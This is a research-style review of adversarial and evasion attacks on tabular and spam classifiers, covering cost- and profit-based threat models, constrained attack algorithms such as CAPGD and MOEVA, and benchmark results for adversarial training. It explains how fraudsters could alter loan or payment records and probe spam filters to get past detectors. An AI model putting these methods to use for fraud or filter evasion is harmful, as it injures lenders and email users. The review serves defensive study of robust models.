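*TabAttackBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, still describes attacks on tabular data as attempts to fool a model while keeping the changes imperceptible. There is a sensible argument for requiring imperceptible changes when a person reviews the model's decisions.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer whose loan application the model would reject, and who falsifies it to get the money. An expert may look at the application, so it has to stay credible. Ballet and colleagues assume that the expert will check important features such as income most carefully. The customer should therefore lie about minor details, such as the number of pets. To express this, they weight each feature's change by its importance:

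$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p^2$$

Here $r$ is the change, $v$ is the list of importance weights and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. If income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, changing income by 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the norm, while changing the number of pets by 0.5 contributes 0.05.

Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient towards the desired answer while keeping the weighted change small and each feature within the range found in the data. They compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary. On four credit datasets, LowProFool succeeded for 86% to 97% of the records and DeepFool for nearly all of them. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in plain L2, but smaller on the weighted measure in every dataset. On German credit data, for example, the plain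 size was 0.344 for LowProFool and 0.210 for DeepFool, while the weighted size was 0.039 for LowProFool and 0.076 for DeepFool. If the weights reflect what an expert looks at, a plain norm is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, even when the attacker wants to hide it.

It is hard to say whether the altered loan applications would escape an expert's notice, because Ballet and colleagues didn't consult any loan officers. They used each feature's correlation with the outcome to estimate how closely an expert would look at it. They also dropped all categories without a natural order, and a check on each feature's range wouldn't catch a ratio that contradicts the stated income and loan. On one dataset, from Australia, the average weighted change was about four times the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, so an altered application typically differed more from its original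 than the most similar application from another customer did.

He and colleagues argue that closeness is only one part of imperceptibility, and propose seven properties.

| Property | How He and colleagues assess it |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Lp distance from the original |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Deviation | Mahalanobis distance from the original, which allows for correlations in the data |
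| Sensitivity | Each numerical feature's change divided by its standard deviation, then added up |
| Immutability | Inspection: did features such as race and sex stay the same? |
| Feasibility | Inspection: is each value realistic? |
| Feature interdependency | Inspection: do related features still agree? |

The Mahalanobis distance of a change $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top V^{-1} \delta}$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.51, while raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 gives 2.24, although the two changes are the same size in every Lp norm. Mahalanobis distance comes closer to what an analyst might notice, since it gives more weight to changes that go against the usual pattern. But He and colleagues still measure it from the original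 record, so it doesn't directly test whether the new record would look strange to someone who hadn't seen the original.

A study by He and colleagues applied five attacks to three kinds of model on five datasets, except that LowProFool ran only on the two datasets without categorical features. DeepFool was the most successful overall. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually made the least perceptible changes on two of the models, but on the third, a linear one, it succeeded at most 26% of the time. For the attacks without a fixed limit on the size of the change, successful changes tended to be larger than failed ones, so He and colleagues conclude that success trades off against imperceptibility. None of the attacks kept the number of changed features low. On a diabetes dataset with eight numerical features, they changed more than seven on average.

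Some of the resulting records were absurd. In a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old man with no earlier offences into an 18-year-old with 38. It also changed his race, but left his age group as "greater than 45". LowProFool is meant to leave important features alone, but it changed the two that most influenced the model, raising one patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and their glucose from 74 to 199.

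A record that puts an 18-year-old in the over-45 group is faulty whether or not anybody reads it. The last two properties in the table, feasibility and interdependency, are mostly about which records can exist, so they matter just as much in a fully automated system. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, notes that both automated systems and experts often easily detect changes that break the rules of the data. Immutability is less clear-cut. He and colleagues protect race and sex partly on ethical grounds. Those grounds are a good reason for a lender not to use these features, but they won't stop a fraudster from lying about them.

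The other four properties matter when somebody reviews the records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites research with a major bank to argue that imperceptibility remains important where people check decisions by hand, since they could stop an attack that fools the model. This argument fits large loans better than card payments because, as Zeng and colleagues note, no bank can afford to review every transaction manually.

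Even then, closeness to the original is often the wrong test. If the bank has kept an earlier application from the same customer, an analyst can compare the two, so a small change is safer for the attacker than a large one. Otherwise the application only has to avoid raising suspicion, and the $5,000 request is as believable as the $20,000 one. Kireev and colleagues suggest treating the chance of being caught as another factor that reduces the attacker's expected gain, instead of banning every noticeable change.

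### Lp norms fail for images too

Norms have the same two faults in the field they came from. One, as Sharif and colleagues point out, is that closeness in an Lp norm isn't necessary for two images to look alike. They cite shifted and rotated photographs in which at least one colour value changed by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Closeness isn't sufficient either. Sharif and colleagues ran one study with digits and two with small colour photographs, with 399 participants in total. Each study used two sets of altered images at the same distance from the originals. One set was made to look as similar to the originals as possible, according to a measure of visual structure called SSIM, and the other as different as possible. Separate groups of people labelled the originals and each altered set.

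| Limit | Originals labelled correctly | Altered to look similar | Altered to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The distance was the same across each row, so it can't explain why people did so much worse on the last set.

Sharif and colleagues claim only that the limits on earlier attacks would have allowed visible changes, not that those attacks were visible. They tested thumbnails from two datasets and checked whether people still gave the right label, not whether they noticed a change. A lower limit might exclude the misleading images, but it might also exclude attacks that work.

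SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, also misjudges some pairs of images, so it isn't a ready replacement for a distance limit. It scored photographs of two different animals 0.89 out of 1, but scored a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy only 0.36. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. If an image has to pass two tests, it fails whenever either test wrongly rejects it, and if passing one is enough, it gets through whenever either wrongly accepts it. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers also show their altered images to people.

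## What can replace similarity as the limit on the attacker?

The $5,000 loan request lay far outside the norm ball, but making it cost the fraudster only the $15,000 they gave up by asking for less. This suggests replacing distance with a limit based on how much money, time or effort each change takes, compared with what the attacker gains if the input gets through. Spam researchers were already using limits like this about ten years before the panda example.

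### Spam filters and prices

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ costs the spammer $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$, and the costs of separate changes add up. A message that gets through earns the spammer a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if their total cost is less than that amount.

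Their filter is naive Bayes, then the standard choice. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate email, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. If $s_i$ is the score from feature $i$ and $\text{gap}(x)$ is how far the message is above the threshold, the spammer's problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_i W_i(x_i, x'_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \left[s_i(x_i) - s_i(x'_i)\right] \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

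In the standard problem from image research, the attacker does as much damage as possible within a fixed limit. Here the message must get through, and the attacker minimises the total cost of the changes needed. Suppose a message is 3 points above the threshold and each added word has a cost of 1. If "syntax" lowers the score by 2 and "workshop" lowers it by 1.5, the spammer adds both, for a total cost of 2. Choosing the combination with the lowest cost is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it fast enough to solve.

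In response, the filter identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into each incoming message, and adds up their probabilities. A message full of innocent words that scores just below the threshold therefore becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of them. When the spammer could add about 20 words to each message, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. Naive Bayes then missed 408 messages, and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

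These results overstate how well the defence works, because the filter is given the spammer's exact costs and the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. The filter also relies on the spammer behaving as predicted. Its formula treats an obvious spam message as legitimate if it could have been disguised at low cost, since a rational spammer would have disguised it, so a spammer who sends such a message unchanged could get it through.

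The game didn't stabilize over several rounds. The filter learned to associate the added words with spam, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and the spammer went back to using them.

### Finding the cheapest message by asking

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of the filter. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and the ability to send test messages. The aim is to find the cheapest accepted message without having to learn the whole decision boundary. The cost of a message $x$ is

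$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - b_i|$$

where $b$ is the message that the spammer would most like to send and $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$. Deleting the product's name would presumably cost more than deleting most other words.

This is a weighted L1 distance, so a cost can still have the form of a distance. The weights stand for lost sales and effort rather than visible change, so the attacker can use a message that looks nothing like $b$ if the changes have a low cost.

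If a linear filter's features can take any value, the cheapest attack changes only one of them. Suppose changing one feature by a unit costs $1 and lowers the score by 2 points, while changing another by a unit costs $4 and lowers it by 5 points. The first change lowers the score by 2 points per dollar and the second by only 1.25, so the attacker should change only the first feature. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can get as close as they like to the lowest possible cost with a manageable number of queries.

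If the features only record whether a word is present, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer may be computationally intractable, but the attacker doesn't need to know this. They start from the accepted message and undo its differences from $b$ one at a time, keeping each change that the filter still accepts. Then they try replacing any two of the remaining differences with a single new one. When neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice as many differences from $b$ as necessary, which makes it at most twice as far from $b$ as the best accepted message if all changes count equally. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many differences existed, one of its changes would do more to get the message accepted than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the attacker would already have replaced those two with it.

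Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past a maximum entropy model, another kind of linear filter. For more than half of the messages, the number of words changed was within 17% of the minimum, and in the worst case it was 50% above. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum entropy model in which the attack couldn't start because it didn't find a single word that mattered.

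The cost function counts changed words but not queries. The median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary needed 261,000 test messages, and even the easiest combination of filter and word list needed about 9,000. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that knowledge of the domain can greatly reduce the number of queries. Still, a spammer whose provider blocks repeated probing would probably find the queries a bigger obstacle than the word changes.

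### From cost to profit

According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned this approach once adversarial examples became a topic in computer vision. Their work revives it for fraud and credit data. They write $\mathcal{F}(x, y)$ for the feasible set of a record $x$ with label $y$, and $c(x, x')$ for the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$. This cost must be zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, but it doesn't have to be symmetric.

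An attacker with a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ tries to solve

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') \neq y\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the model and the bracket counts as 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. This is the standard problem with a price in place of the norm. It still gives the attacker the same budget for every record, however much or little the record is worth.

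To fix this, Kireev and colleagues add the gain $g(x^*)$, which is what the attacker earns if the adversarial example $x^*$ succeeds. The utility is the gain minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches some margin $\tau$:

$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*) \ge \tau$$

If the attacker can't change the gain, $g(x^*)$ equals $g(x)$ and the condition becomes

$$c(x, x^*) \le g(x) - \tau$$

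This is again a limit on cost, but each record now has its own limit, because the attacker will spend more on a record that is worth more.

Suppose a detector blocks two fraudulent payments, of $200 and $2,000, and either would get through if it came from a different device. Switching devices costs $30. A researcher who sets a cost limit of $20 would report that both payments are safe to ignore, although the fraudster stands to make $170 on one and $1,970 on the other. If the budget is instead the payment's value minus a margin of $10, the budgets are $190 and $1,990, and both payments count as attacks.

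Raising the cost limit to $30 would also catch these two, but it would count a $25 payment as well, and no sensible fraudster would spend $30 to steal $25. A single limit also fails for a disguise that costs $300, which is worth buying for the $2,000 payment but not for the $200 one. Any limit high enough to allow the disguise for the larger payment would allow it for both.

One of the datasets that Kireev and colleagues used contains Twitter accounts, and the attacker wants a bot to pass as a person. With $1,000 to spend on each account, the attack succeeded for 80% of them, averaged over three kinds of model. When the attacker couldn't spend more than an account was worth, it succeeded for 22%. Most of the possible attacks therefore weren't worth their cost, although the 22% figure depends on the researchers' rough guess that an account is worth a dollar per follower.

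### Searching for an affordable attack

Kireev and colleagues search for these attacks by treating the feasible set as a graph whose nodes are records. An edge joins two records that differ in one feature, and its length is the cost of that change. The graph is too large to build in full, so the search builds only the parts it visits and restricts continuous features to a grid of values.

Best-first search keeps a queue of promising records, takes out the best one, checks whether it fools the model, and adds its neighbours to the queue. Here "best" means the largest rise in the model's score for the answer the attacker wants, per dollar:

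$$\frac{s(x'') - s(x')}{c(x', x'')}$$

where $s$ is that score and $x''$ is a neighbour of $x'$. The search needs only the model's scores, so it also works on models without usable gradients. Kireev and colleagues cut the queue down to a single record, which makes the search greedy. Keeping 10 or 100 records took longer and didn't find more attacks.

A greedy search can spend more than necessary. Suppose a payment needs 0.35 more points to pass. Changing the device adds 0.10 for $0.10, changing the email domain adds 0.15 for $0.20, and changing the card adds 0.40 for $20. (The prices are from Kireev and colleagues, but the scores are invented.) The search starts with the changes that add the most points per dollar, so it changes the device and then the email domain, which leaves the payment 0.10 short. It then changes the card too, for a total of $20.30, although changing only the card would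 have been enough and cost $20.

Kireev and colleagues compared their search with a slower one that always finds the cheapest attack. The median attack from their search cost no more than the minimum and the average cost 1.8 times as much, though a few outliers cost over 100 times as much. They also compared their search with an adapted version of projected gradient descent, but only on TabNet, a neural network for tables. Projected gradient descent succeeded less often there and produced more expensive attacks.

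| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Attacker's gain | Accuracy of undefended model | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot: over 3,400 accounts | Likes, retweets, tweets and replies, at $0.025 to $2 | Number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS: about 600,000 payments | Device ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) | Amount of the payment | 75.5% | 68.5% |
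| HomeCredit: about 300,000 loan applications | 28 of the 33 features, mostly at $0.10 to $1,000 | Amount of the loan | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On the payment data, the search turned nearly every example into a successful attack on TabNet, for an average profit of $125. The success rate against a logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate to begin with. On the loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, assuming the applicant never repays any of the loan.

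The prices are a mixture of research and guesswork. Kireev and colleagues took the cost of a new card from darknet markets, but picked $1,000 for a fake diploma "for the sake of an example". Their most elaborate price is for raising a credit score, which people can do by paying somebody with an excellent record to share credit with them. In the model, each deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the top score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. A plain norm on the scores cannot represent these equal costs.

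The experiments also left out features that depend on one another, so no loan-to-income ratio could contradict the income. The feasible set is every positive number and every listed category.

### Training against a price list

For adversarial training, the graph search is too slow. One attack takes thousands of evaluations of the model, and training needs a new attack on every example in every round. Kireev and colleagues therefore train against a looser version of the problem that projected gradient descent can handle. They one-hot encode the categories and let the attacker move part of the way between them at a proportional price. For numerical features, they set one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. The cost of a change is then

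$$\bar{c}(x, x') = \sum_{i \in C} \frac{m_i}{2}\,\|x_i - x'_i\|_1 \; + \; \sum_{j \in N} \left( c_j^{-}\,[x_j - x'_j]_+ + c_j^{+}\,[x'_j - x_j]_+ \right)$$

where $C$ and $N$ are the categorical and numerical features, $m_i$ is the price of the cheapest switch in category $i$, and $[t]_+$ is $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A full switch changes two columns by 1 each, so it costs $m_i$, and a switch that goes half way costs half of that.

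Many of the resulting training records are impossible, which wastes some effort, but the relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so every attack that the attacker could really afford is still in the set. To defend against a profit-seeker, the same procedure gives each record its own budget of $g(x) - \tau$, or zero if this is negative. (Most defences for decision trees set a separate limit on each feature instead, which leaves out the total bill.)

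Before evaluating the trained models, Kireev and colleagues tried removing every feature that the attacker could change. On the Twitter data, this lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and made the model immune to every attack in the threat model, so they did not use adversarial training there. On the loan data, the model without those features did little better than random guessing.

Training against a cost limit worked when the attacker had the assumed budget or less. On the payment data, it also made the model more robust to attackers seeking profit, but by the time the limit reached $30, the model had lost so much accuracy that removing the features was the better choice. This makes sense, because changing all three features costs only $20.30, so the model has to withstand every combination of them and can't get much use out of them.

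Training with a fixed budget barely helped against profit-seekers on the loan data, and one model trained with a $4,000 budget gave them a higher profit than the undefended model. Training with a budget for each record did better. Even when it protected only against attackers who wanted at least $1 million per loan, it cut the success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. It also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget, although training against a fixed budget worked better when that budget was small. Kireev and colleagues recommend this profit-based version for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants.

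All of this assumes that the attacker's gain is fixed. In a further test on the payment data, the attacker could also change the amount of the payment. Both kinds of training still helped, but training against a more demanding attack no longer reliably produced a more robust model. The test charged the attacker $1 for every dollar they added, so a larger payment brought no extra profit. The case of a fraudster with a stolen card, who doesn't pay for the increase, remains untested.

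### Is a lower bound on the costs enough?

A defender can hardly know what a criminal pays for a SIM card. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the price is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

This reasoning is logically valid. If no change's estimated price is above its true price, everything the real attacker can afford is also affordable at the estimated prices. The defender has therefore tested against a larger set of inputs than necessary, which can only make the model look worse than it is.

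The bound has to hold for every change the attacker might make, including any the defender forgot to list. It also has to account for purchases that the attacker can use more than once. A $20 card that a fraudster uses for ten payments costs $2 per payment, so a defender who enters $20 has overestimated the price by a factor of ten.

The defender needs an upper bound on the attacker's budget. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model for a budget of $10 and attacked it with $1,000, the attacker made a high profit. The failure against profit-seekers on the loan data probably has the same cause, since an attacker who expects to keep a loan of several hundred thousand dollars can spend far more than $4,000 to get it. Against a profit-seeker, the defender has to avoid underestimating the gain or overestimating the margin.

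The claim also assumes that the model is robust at the estimated prices, which testing can't fully establish. The search is greedy and checks only points on a grid, so it may miss an attack that exists.

A bound that is too low is safe but reduces accuracy. Zero is a lower bound on any price, but a defender who used it would have to ignore every changeable feature, losing 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on the Twitter data and 12.4 on the loan data. The paper's closing section is more cautious than the claim. It says the main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's objective, costs, budget and gains, and it calls for more work on what happens when these estimates are wrong.

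### When honest people adapt too

The argument for a lower bound also assumes that only attackers change their inputs. Loan applicants, students and job seekers all have reasons to look good to a model, whether or not they deserve the result they want. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study this situation. Somebody publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1), and each person with features $x$ then responds with

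$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \left[ f(x') - c(x, x') \right]$$

Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, so people change their features if they can get accepted for less than 2. A profit-seeking attacker with a fixed gain makes the same calculation, but here everybody makes it.

Their example is a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books for admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children whose families started with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 40 more to get a place. The school can ask for 140. Families with 100 books buy the other 40 and get in, while families with 99 would need 41 and don't try. The school makes no mistakes, but many families buy books they don't read.

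Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold like this is close to the best possible whenever the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference in their values, as with books. For costs in general, even closely approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable.

Now suppose the school has underestimated the price of books, and parents will actually buy only 20. Nobody unqualified gets in, as the lower bound guarantees. But the school also rejects every child whose family started with 100 to 119 books, although it wants these children.

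Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) explain in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that a deliberately cautious estimate can fail because it overstates how far people can change their features, and some people have to change theirs for the classifier to get them right. They prove that for any two cost functions of a common type that weight the features even slightly differently, there is a dataset on which a classifier can be perfect under one function and no better than chance under the other.

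That dataset is a worst case, tailored to the error in the estimate, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also found large losses on ordinary bell-shaped data. If two classes are well separated, and the designer misjudges how far people will move by the full distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, about half of one class ends up on the wrong side and accuracy falls by about 25 percentage points. They suggest training against the worst case in a set of plausible costs, because no single estimate is safe.

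Ignoring people's responses can be just as bad. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could adapt, on data where guessing would get 50%. A method that anticipated the responses with the right cost function restored accuracy to about 80%, except at the lowest values of one cost parameter.

### Paying off a debt or hiding it

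In the school example, buying books doesn't improve a child's schoolwork. Hardt and colleagues build this assumption into the definition by judging each decision against the person's original features. Kireev and colleagues also count an attack as successful if it changes the model's original answer, and explicitly don't require the true class to stay the same. In their view, any attacker who reaches their goal with a feasible record and within budget is a threat.

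This causes no trouble for card fraud, because a payment that the cardholder didn't authorise is fraudulent whatever device or email address is used. Similarly, the payload that a malicious program must keep determines its label. In both cases, something outside the features determines the correct label, so there is no need to rely on closeness to the original input, as there was for the panda.

Credit is a harder case. Suppose a model refuses anyone with more than $6,000 of debt, and two otherwise identical applicants each owe $10,000. The first sells a car and pays off $5,000. The second moves $5,000 to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau. Both records now show a debt of $5,000, so the model approves both. The first applicant has presumably become a better risk, while the second owes as much as before.

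If the original record fixes the right answer, approving either applicant is an error. If the new record fixes it, both approvals are correct. No rule that looks only at the two records can separate the applicants, because both started with the same record and ended with the same record. The label has to come from the problem space, where the two did different things. If $z'$ is the applicant's real situation after the change, $\varphi(z')$ is the record that the lender computes from it and $Y(z')$ is the right answer, the model errs when

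$$f(\varphi(z')) \neq Y(z')$$

The loan experiment by Kireev and colleagues mixes real changes in an applicant's circumstances with faked ones. It prices each extra dollar of income at $1, without saying whether the applicant earned the dollar or invented it. It prices a change in education or family status at $1,000, which would require either forged documents or a permanent change in the person's life. An applicant who really gets a better job counts as a successful attacker, so some attacks may lead to loans that the bank should want to make. Training a model to resist these attacks also teaches it to ignore real improvements in creditworthiness.

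Later work on strategic classification, including papers by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Miller, Milli and Hardt, separates gaming from real improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies a model in which people's responses do improve them. Each feature takes a certain amount of effort per unit of improvement, and people work on the one that raises their score most for the effort. Lowd and Meek's spammer chooses changes in the same way against a linear filter, so a designer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether to prevent it or encourage it.

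The choice between the original-record rule and the real-situation rule hardly matters for some features. The cheapest changes on the loan price list, at $0.10 each, include changing the hour and the day of the week of the application. Moving an application from Friday to Tuesday doesn't make anybody more likely to repay, so if that change turns a correct refusal into an approval, the model has made an error under both rules.

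## How are attacks on tabular data computed, and how often do they succeed?

Kireev and colleagues excluded interdependent features from their experiments. Many real tables have such features, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes an attack that handles them.

The paper sorts the rules by kind. Some features are immutable, meaning the attacker can't change them. In the paper's version of the Lending Club data, these are the 19 features that the lender controls. Data types limit the values a feature can take, so a count must be a whole number and a one-hot category must have exactly one 1. Relations connect features. In a table describing web addresses, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. Each feature also has a lowest and a highest value, which for the loan data are the extremes in the training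 set.

If $\Omega$ is the full list of rules, the attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the record $x$ only if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \models \Omega$$

where the second condition means that the new record obeys every rule. The attacker is therefore limited to the part of the norm ball that lies inside the feasible set.

An ordinary gradient step doesn't enforce the second condition. Take the loan applicant who earns $50,000 and asks for $20,000, and whose record is (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). Suppose the gradient points towards a higher income, a smaller loan and a lower ratio. A step of 0.05 in each direction gives (0.55, 0.35, 0.35), which means an income of $55,000 and a loan of $17,500. But the ratio of those amounts is 0.318, not the 0.35 in the record. In a longer record, the same step might also turn a 36-month term into 36.4 months or change a feature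 that the applicant can't influence. These errors occur because the gradient measures only how the model's output responds to each number, not who controls the number or how the lender calculated it.

### Gradient steps with penalties and repair

Constrained Adaptive PGD, or CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that takes the rules into account. It first turns each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty, a number that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. For the rule about host names, the penalty could be the number of characters by which the host name exceeds the address. CAPGD subtracts the penalties from the loss:

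$$L'(x, y) = L(x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

Steps that raise $L'$ push the record towards a wrong answer while discouraging broken rules. The two aims can conflict, so CAPGD also repairs the record after each step. If a rule defines one feature by a formula, the repair recalculates that feature from the others. In the loan example, it would replace the ratio of 0.35 with 0.318. Leaving out one refinement, each step is

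$$x^{t+1} = R\left(\Pi\left(x^t + \eta^t\, \nabla_x L'(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\eta^t$ is the step size, $\Pi$ moves the record back into the norm ball as before, and $R$ is the repair. The refinement is momentum: each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

The step size starts at twice $\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised $L'$, or if the best value of $L'$ has stopped improving. The attack runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point in the ball, because a single run can get stuck among invalid records.

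The repair step made a difference only on the loan data, where the attack reduced TabNet's accuracy to 30.4% without the step and 6.3% with it. The adaptive step size mattered in more cases. For example, without it, a TabNet model that predicts deaths in intensive care kept 42.3% of its accuracy under attack instead of 10.2%.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* compared CAPGD with two older gradient attacks on four datasets and five kinds of neural network. The older attacks were LowProFool and an earlier version of CAPGD, which used penalties but a fixed schedule of step sizes. CAPGD alone succeeded on 6,597 records, the earlier version alone on 132, and LowProFool alone on three. LowProFool had done far better in the experiments of Ballet and colleagues, where it didn't have to respect categories or relations. Other attacks also ignore some of these constraints. According to *Constrained Adaptive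 Attack*, one that Cartella and colleagues designed for fraud detectors in 2021 handles categories and whole numbers but not relations.

### Genetic search

CAPGD did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five models on one dataset, which describes network traffic from a university. Some of the traffic comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The records have to obey 360 rules. For instance, an attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet can be larger than 1,500 bytes.

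MOEVA, a slower attack, doesn't use gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records and repeatedly combines and mutates them, making 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations. It ranks the candidates by three numbers, all of which should be low:

- the probability that the model gives to the right answer
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

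MOEVA treats these as separate objectives instead of adding them up. The search can therefore keep a candidate that fools the model but slightly breaks a rule, as well as a valid one that doesn't fool the model yet. Combining the two later may produce a valid candidate that fools the model. Because the search needs only the model's scores, it also works on decision trees. On the botnet data, it reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

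The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. An attack succeeds only if the final record is valid, lies within the distance limit and the model mislabels it. On one phishing detector, CAPGD took a second and left the model with 10.9% accuracy. MOEVA alone took 75 seconds and left 18.2%, while CAA took 17 seconds and left 8.9%.

The paper also tested a best-first graph search like the one Kireev and colleagues used. It succeeded on only five records that both CAPGD and MOEVA missed, and on one model it took almost three hours, while CAA took 25 seconds. But CAA can't replace that search, because it limits how far a record moves and doesn't consider what the change costs or earns the attacker.

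### Results from over 200 models

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy then built a benchmark around CAA. *Tabular Bench* (2024) tests the attack on more than 200 models across five tasks: credit scoring (28 features), phishing detection (63), predicting survival in intensive care (186), botnet detection (756) and malware detection (24,222). The models use five neural-network architectures for tables: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. The attacker can move each record by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.

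The benchmark attacks only the class that somebody might want to disguise, such as phishing addresses, botnet traffic or loans that the borrower didn't repay. In the intensive care data, this class is the patients who died, though it's unclear who would falsify their records. The clean figures below are therefore the share of this class that the model detects when there is no attack, and the robust figures are the share it still detects under CAA.

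| Task and model | Clean | Robust | Clean after adversarial training | Robust after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |

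Without adversarial training, the attack on the credit TabTransformer succeeded for 89% of the bad loans that the model would otherwise have caught. With adversarial training, it succeeded for 5%, a much better result than adversarial training usually gives on images. The training reduced the model's performance only slightly. Accuracy on all loans, good and bad, fell from 63.3% to 59.0%, and the model's ability to rank loans by risk hardly changed.

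Adversarial training helped some models much more than others. VIME remained weak on the credit data, and STG got worse. These results contradict Simonetto and colleagues' own statement that adversarial training improved robustness in every case. After adversarial training, STG caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

A model can also get a high score by raising too many alarms, so a robust accuracy figure for one class means little unless the false alarms are known too. After adversarial training, the phishing version of TabNet caught 99.5% of phishing addresses without an attack and 91.8% under attack. But its accuracy on all addresses was only 70.0%, and more than a third of the addresses it flagged were harmless. One of the botnet models scored 100% with and without an attack because it labelled almost all traffic as malicious.

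The benchmark also tested training on synthetic records. Trained generator models produced most of them, while a simpler method called Cutmix combined half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class. Synthetic data sometimes helped a lot when combined with adversarial training. With one generator, VIME's robust figure on the credit data rose from 10.4% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on all loans fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. No method of making records was best in every case, and Cutmix often beat the generators.

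### Why an attack without the rules ranks models wrongly

Simonetto and colleagues repeated each test with an attack that did not account for the rules. The results for phishing models without adversarial training show how misleading such an attack can be.

| Phishing model | Caught when the attack ignores the rules | Caught when the attack follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
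| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

RLN has the best figure in the first column, but it catches about one phishing address in ten when the attack follows the rules. The two best models in the first column are among the three worst in the other column.

The main reason is that the benchmark counts invalid records as failed attacks, on the assumption that a real system would reject them. An attack that ignores the rules can therefore fail even when the model misclassifies the records it produces. On the credit data, this attack failed on essentially every record for all five models. RLN kept its 68.3% under that attack and dropped to zero under the other. The loan model that Zeng and colleagues tested had looked safe for the same reason.

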